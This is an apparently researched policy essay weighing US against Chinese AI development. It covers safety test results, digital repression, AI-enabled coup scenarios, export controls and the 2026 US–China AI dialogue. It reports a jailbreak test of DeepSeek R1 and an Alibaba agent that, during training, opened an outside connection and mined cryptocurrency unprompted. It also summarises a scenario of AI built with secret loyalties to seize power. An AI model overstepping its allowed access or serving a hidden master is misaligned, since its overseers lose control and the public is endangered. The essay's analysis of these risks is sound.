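Tomás B. (2025), in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, complains that American writers treat it as an axiom that AGI controlled by the Chinese Communist Party would be worse than AGI controlled by the US government. Like nearly four in five people worldwide, he is a citizen of neither country, and he asks what life would be like for someone like him under each one's AI. American elections may restrain an American president at home, but people in Nigeria or Peru can't vote in them.

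*How good would a CCP dominated AI future be?* takes a fairly utilitarian view, on which welfare is what ultimately matters, and finds some of the usual objections to the Communist Party less decisive over the long term than they seem. It concedes that such a future looks considerably worse to anyone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake. Evidence about AI won't resolve this disagreement about values.

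A better argument for the presumption is that democracies can correct their mistakes more easily. A free press can report that an AI system is hurting people, a court can stop it, and voters can remove whoever approved it. Foreigners benefit from this too, though less reliably. The argument assumes that these checks would survive powerful AI. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks why a technology strong enough to overwhelm every other source of national power would stay under American control. He also calls the case for a grave danger from a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated".

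### How safe are Chinese models?

Anthropic's *2028* collects the main evidence that developers in China take less care. In 2025 only three of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested models with a common jailbreak, a phrasing that gets a request past a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A separate assessment in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused dangerous weapons questions far less often than the leading American models. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their models, and anyone who downloads a model can strip out its safeguards.

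Anthropic and CAISI both have a side in this competition, but the gap between 94% and 8% is too large for bias alone to explain. It shows that DeepSeek's model had weak defences against malicious users. It is much weaker evidence about whether Chinese systems are likely to act against their developers on their own initiative, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did. At least one Chinese agent has done so. In a paper from December 2025, a team affiliated with Alibaba reported that during training its ROME agent had opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to. Outsiders can't tell how common such incidents are in China, because companies there rarely publish safety tests and may not publish accidents either.

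Independent safety grades also vary among companies in the same country. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for winter 2025 gave its highest mark, a C+, to Anthropic and OpenAI. Two other American companies, Meta and xAI, scored in the D range, as did China's Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI as capable as people. The graders rely heavily on what companies disclose, so a secretive company can score badly even if its private practices are good. Still, by this measure a victory for xAI would be no safer than one for Zhipu, so knowing that democracies lead is a poor guide to whether careful companies lead.

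Chinese institutions have written about the same dangers as Western institutions. Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, lists loss of human control and help with weapons of mass destruction among the risks of AI. Two months earlier, the consultancy Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework with "red lines" that a model must not cross. The laboratory then tested Chinese and Western models against it. The Chinese company Zhipu signed the safety commitments that leading AI companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024.

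These documents are mostly advice. The test that a chatbot must pass before release in China covers 31 risks, and a model escaping its developer's control isn't one of them. The test checks carefully whether the model will insult the Party, but that doesn't show whether an agent with internet access will stay within its task.

China's leaders have strong reasons of their own to want controllable AI. The Communist Party doesn't tolerate rival centres of power, and an AI system that ignored its orders would be one. Xi Jinping called for keeping AI under human control at a meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Hanania, in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, wonders why a state that censors video games to protect public morals isn't already slowing AI research. Perhaps its leaders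 think the danger is distant, or are more afraid of falling behind. Ben Buchanan suspects they overestimate their ability to control the technology.

People who want control of an AI may also fail to notice when they are losing it. In Wuhan in early 2020, police reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the new coronavirus. An engineer in a Chinese laboratory who noticed a model behaving strangely might also hesitate to embarrass their superiors, although the ROME team did publish what it found. American companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet too, but an employee who resigns in protest can talk to the press.

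On balance, the evidence supports a fairly strong claim that Chinese models have had weaker safeguards against misuse, but only a weak one about disobedience. If there is a decisive reason to fear AI built by autocracies, it is more likely to be what rulers would do with a system that works as they intend.

### What AI adds to repression

Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, report that the average country's score for digital repression, which covers surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation, rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. The number of countries scoring above the average rose from 86 to 91. They attribute much of this rise to AI, because it lets security forces search messages, bank records and camera footage much faster than people can, and poorer states can increasingly afford it as its price falls. The increase alone can't prove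 that AI caused it, since governments also became more repressive in ways unrelated to software. But the facial recognition that Chinese police bought after unrest does seem to have reduced later protests.

Moscow's metro shows how an ordinary service can become a tool of repression. Its Sfera system recognises passengers' faces and supports a payment service that lets them travel without a ticket. Bernard describes how police have used Sfera to find people who had taken part in earlier protests and arrest them before the next one.

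Anthropic's *2028* argues that more capable AI could remove an old limit on tyranny. Rulers have always needed many people to watch, report and arrest their fellow citizens, and those people can be lazy, sympathetic or corrupt. A human censor can read perhaps a few thousand messages a day, but a language model could read every message and notice when someone who praises censorship out of fear is being sarcastic.

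Rulers may still struggle to use AI against dissent, because systems that predict it either miss real opponents or flag loyal citizens. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes China swinging between these two mistakes, tightening control until people get angry and then abruptly loosening it. For example, local officials enforced the "zero covid" rules for almost three years. In November 2022 protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no forbidden words to block, and within weeks the government had dropped most of the rules.

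This limit is real, but it may shrink. The article is right that better engineering can't remove the dilemma, since no predictor is perfect, but it can reduce both kinds of mistake. In the earlier example of a city with a million people, a tenfold improvement would cut the false alarms from about 10,000 to about 1,000, which a determined police force could tolerate. The protesters of 2022 changed a policy, but the Party stayed in power, and police later used phone data to trace some of them.

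People can use the same technology against their rulers. Feldstein and Joshi write that new channels of communication helped Hungarians vote out a powerful incumbent, and that protesters with smartphones forced out the leaders of Nepal and Bangladesh. But Hungary still held multiparty elections, and none of the three countries was as closed as China. AI probably helps whoever already has more freedom to use it, which in a closed autocracy is the state.

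The problem also arises in democracies. The study that Bernard describes also covers American number-plate cameras, British facial-recognition vans, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud and Lavender, which the Israeli army used to identify militants. The researchers found the clearest control of information and pre-emptive repression in the Chinese and Russian systems. In the American and Israeli systems, they were more concerned about safeguards that exist mainly on paper. They could find out more about the technology behind the Xinjiang system than about the American cameras, which are made by a private company. Six systems are too few to support a general comparison of regimes, but they show that democratic government doesn't always prevent the problem.

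### Seizing power in a democracy

If AI can replace the people who carry out a ruler's orders, it could also help someone overthrow a democracy. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided force, and within hours lawmakers got inside and voted down the decree. Robots under the president's command would not have held back in this way unless someone had designed them to.

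*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a small group take power. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is loyal to them personally. Someone could plant a secret loyalty in a system that appears to serve everyone. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

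In one of their scenarios, the US government puts all advanced AI development under a single project to protect national security. The head of the project gradually replaces his researchers with AI workers who answer only to him, and has them build the same loyalty into every later system. The armed forces buy those systems. When the president threatens a foreign war, the head of the project surrounds the White House with robots and declares himself head of state.

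One good protection against such a plot has been that it would need many skilled people who were willing to commit treason and trusted each other not to talk. That protection gets weaker as AI does more of the research, because the plotters need fewer accomplices. Nothing like this has happened, and today's systems couldn't do it, so the case for the danger rests on reasoning rather than past examples.

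A government hurrying to beat China has reasons to centralise AI development, keep it secret and skip independent checks, which are the conditions Davidson and his colleagues fear. Amodei acknowledged part of this in January 2026 when he warned, in a passage Futurism quotes, that tools for fighting autocracies could "be turned inward to create tyranny in our own countries". Davidson and his colleagues want developers to make AI refuse to help with coups, let outsiders audit it for hidden loyalties and share the strongest capabilities among several bodies. A democracy could adopt all of these measures without China's agreement, though each might reduce its lead.

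### Comparing the responses

Governments and companies have proposed four main responses to AI built outside any agreement. They do different things about the three problems.

| Response | Disobedient AI | Repression in autocracies | Values outside an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a lead | Helps if the leader spends the time on safety | Little effect | Gives democracies more influence over other countries' products and rules |
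| Controls on chips | Slow the strongest foreign systems | Little effect on tools that already work | No direct effect |
| Verified limits | Slow everyone, if inspectors can catch cheats | Little effect | No direct effect |
| Narrow safety agreements | Spread warnings and good tests | None, and may help rulers to control their own AI | Leave them alone on purpose |

A lead in AI is useful because companies can give up part of it to work on safety. If American companies were 18 months ahead of Chinese companies, they could pause for a year of safety work and still be six months ahead, assuming the Chinese companies kept up the same pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier* relies on this idea, and Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, describes the resulting tension between moving too fast and letting China catch up. But a company that won't give up any of its lead gets no safety from it. Zvi Mowshowitz,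 in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set a good example, and so gives others a reason to race too.

Export controls are the main tool for keeping the lead. Tarun Chhabra (2025), of Anthropic, told the US Senate that access to advanced chips and the machines that make them was the most important factor anyone could control. The controls seem to limit what Chinese companies can attempt. They do much less to limit repression, because recognising faces or filtering messages takes far less computing power than training a leading model, and China already does both. In 2019 the US government tried to target repression more directly by blacklisting several Chinese makers of cameras and facial recognition over their role in Xinjiang, but those companies could still sell to Chinese police.

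The controls also strain relations with China. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay in the magazine Current Affairs, accuses Amodei of overlooking the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive steps look like aggression to another and both end up less secure. A Chinese state newspaper's reaction to his September essay, which it called a "Cold War playbook", fits that description. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by KNBA, asks how the two countries are supposed to cooperate on safety while the United States restricts China's access to computing power. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the American approach risks a conflict and undermines any global framework for safety. In terms of the race model, these critics think the controls increase the laggard's enmity more than they extend the lead. Nobody has measured either effect well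 enough to say who is right.

Verified limits would apply to both sides. Amodei describes four levels of possible deals with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Compliance would be hard to check. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever cheats while others pause could take the lead. The New Indian Express compares the problem to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but not underground tests. A satellite can count missiles and see a large data centre, but it can't tell whether the machines inside are training a new model or answering users' questions.

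That suggests starting with things inspectors can count, such as chips and electricity, even though more efficient methods would let a country do more with the same resources. Preparation could begin before there is a treaty to verify. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends using the talks with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways to check compliance with them.

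China would also have to want a deal. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China won't accept one that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to use the threat of throttling to get terms that bind both sides. If this is right, it would be hard for the United States to secure both agreed limits and a lasting lead.

Narrow agreements require less common ground. Two governments that disagree about free speech can both want to keep terrorists from making a virus and to hear quickly about a runaway AI agent. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a partial nuclear test ban less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But such agreements do nothing for Mara. If American researchers helped Chinese ones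 make AI more reliable, they might also make her government's surveillance more reliable. Supporters of these agreements rarely mention that risk, though it may be worth taking because an engineered pandemic would kill people in her country too.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China are trying the narrow approach. After Xi visited the United States in September 2026, China's foreign ministry said the two countries would set up a channel for communicating about incidents and hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China said only that it respected the American wording.

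The announcement left most practical questions open. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on when to notify each other. An obvious case would be an autonomous agent breaking into computers in the other country. Other experts suggested accidents that cause serious physical or economic damage, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has mentioned uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups as possible subjects, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

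Before the summit, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both sides to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of development. The two governments have announced nothing that goes that far. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He thinks China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, which makes any deal harder.

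In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) adds that he expected that month's summit in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue and warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

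Six days later the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China threatened countermeasures.

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump said he opposed global rules that could constrain AI. They expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
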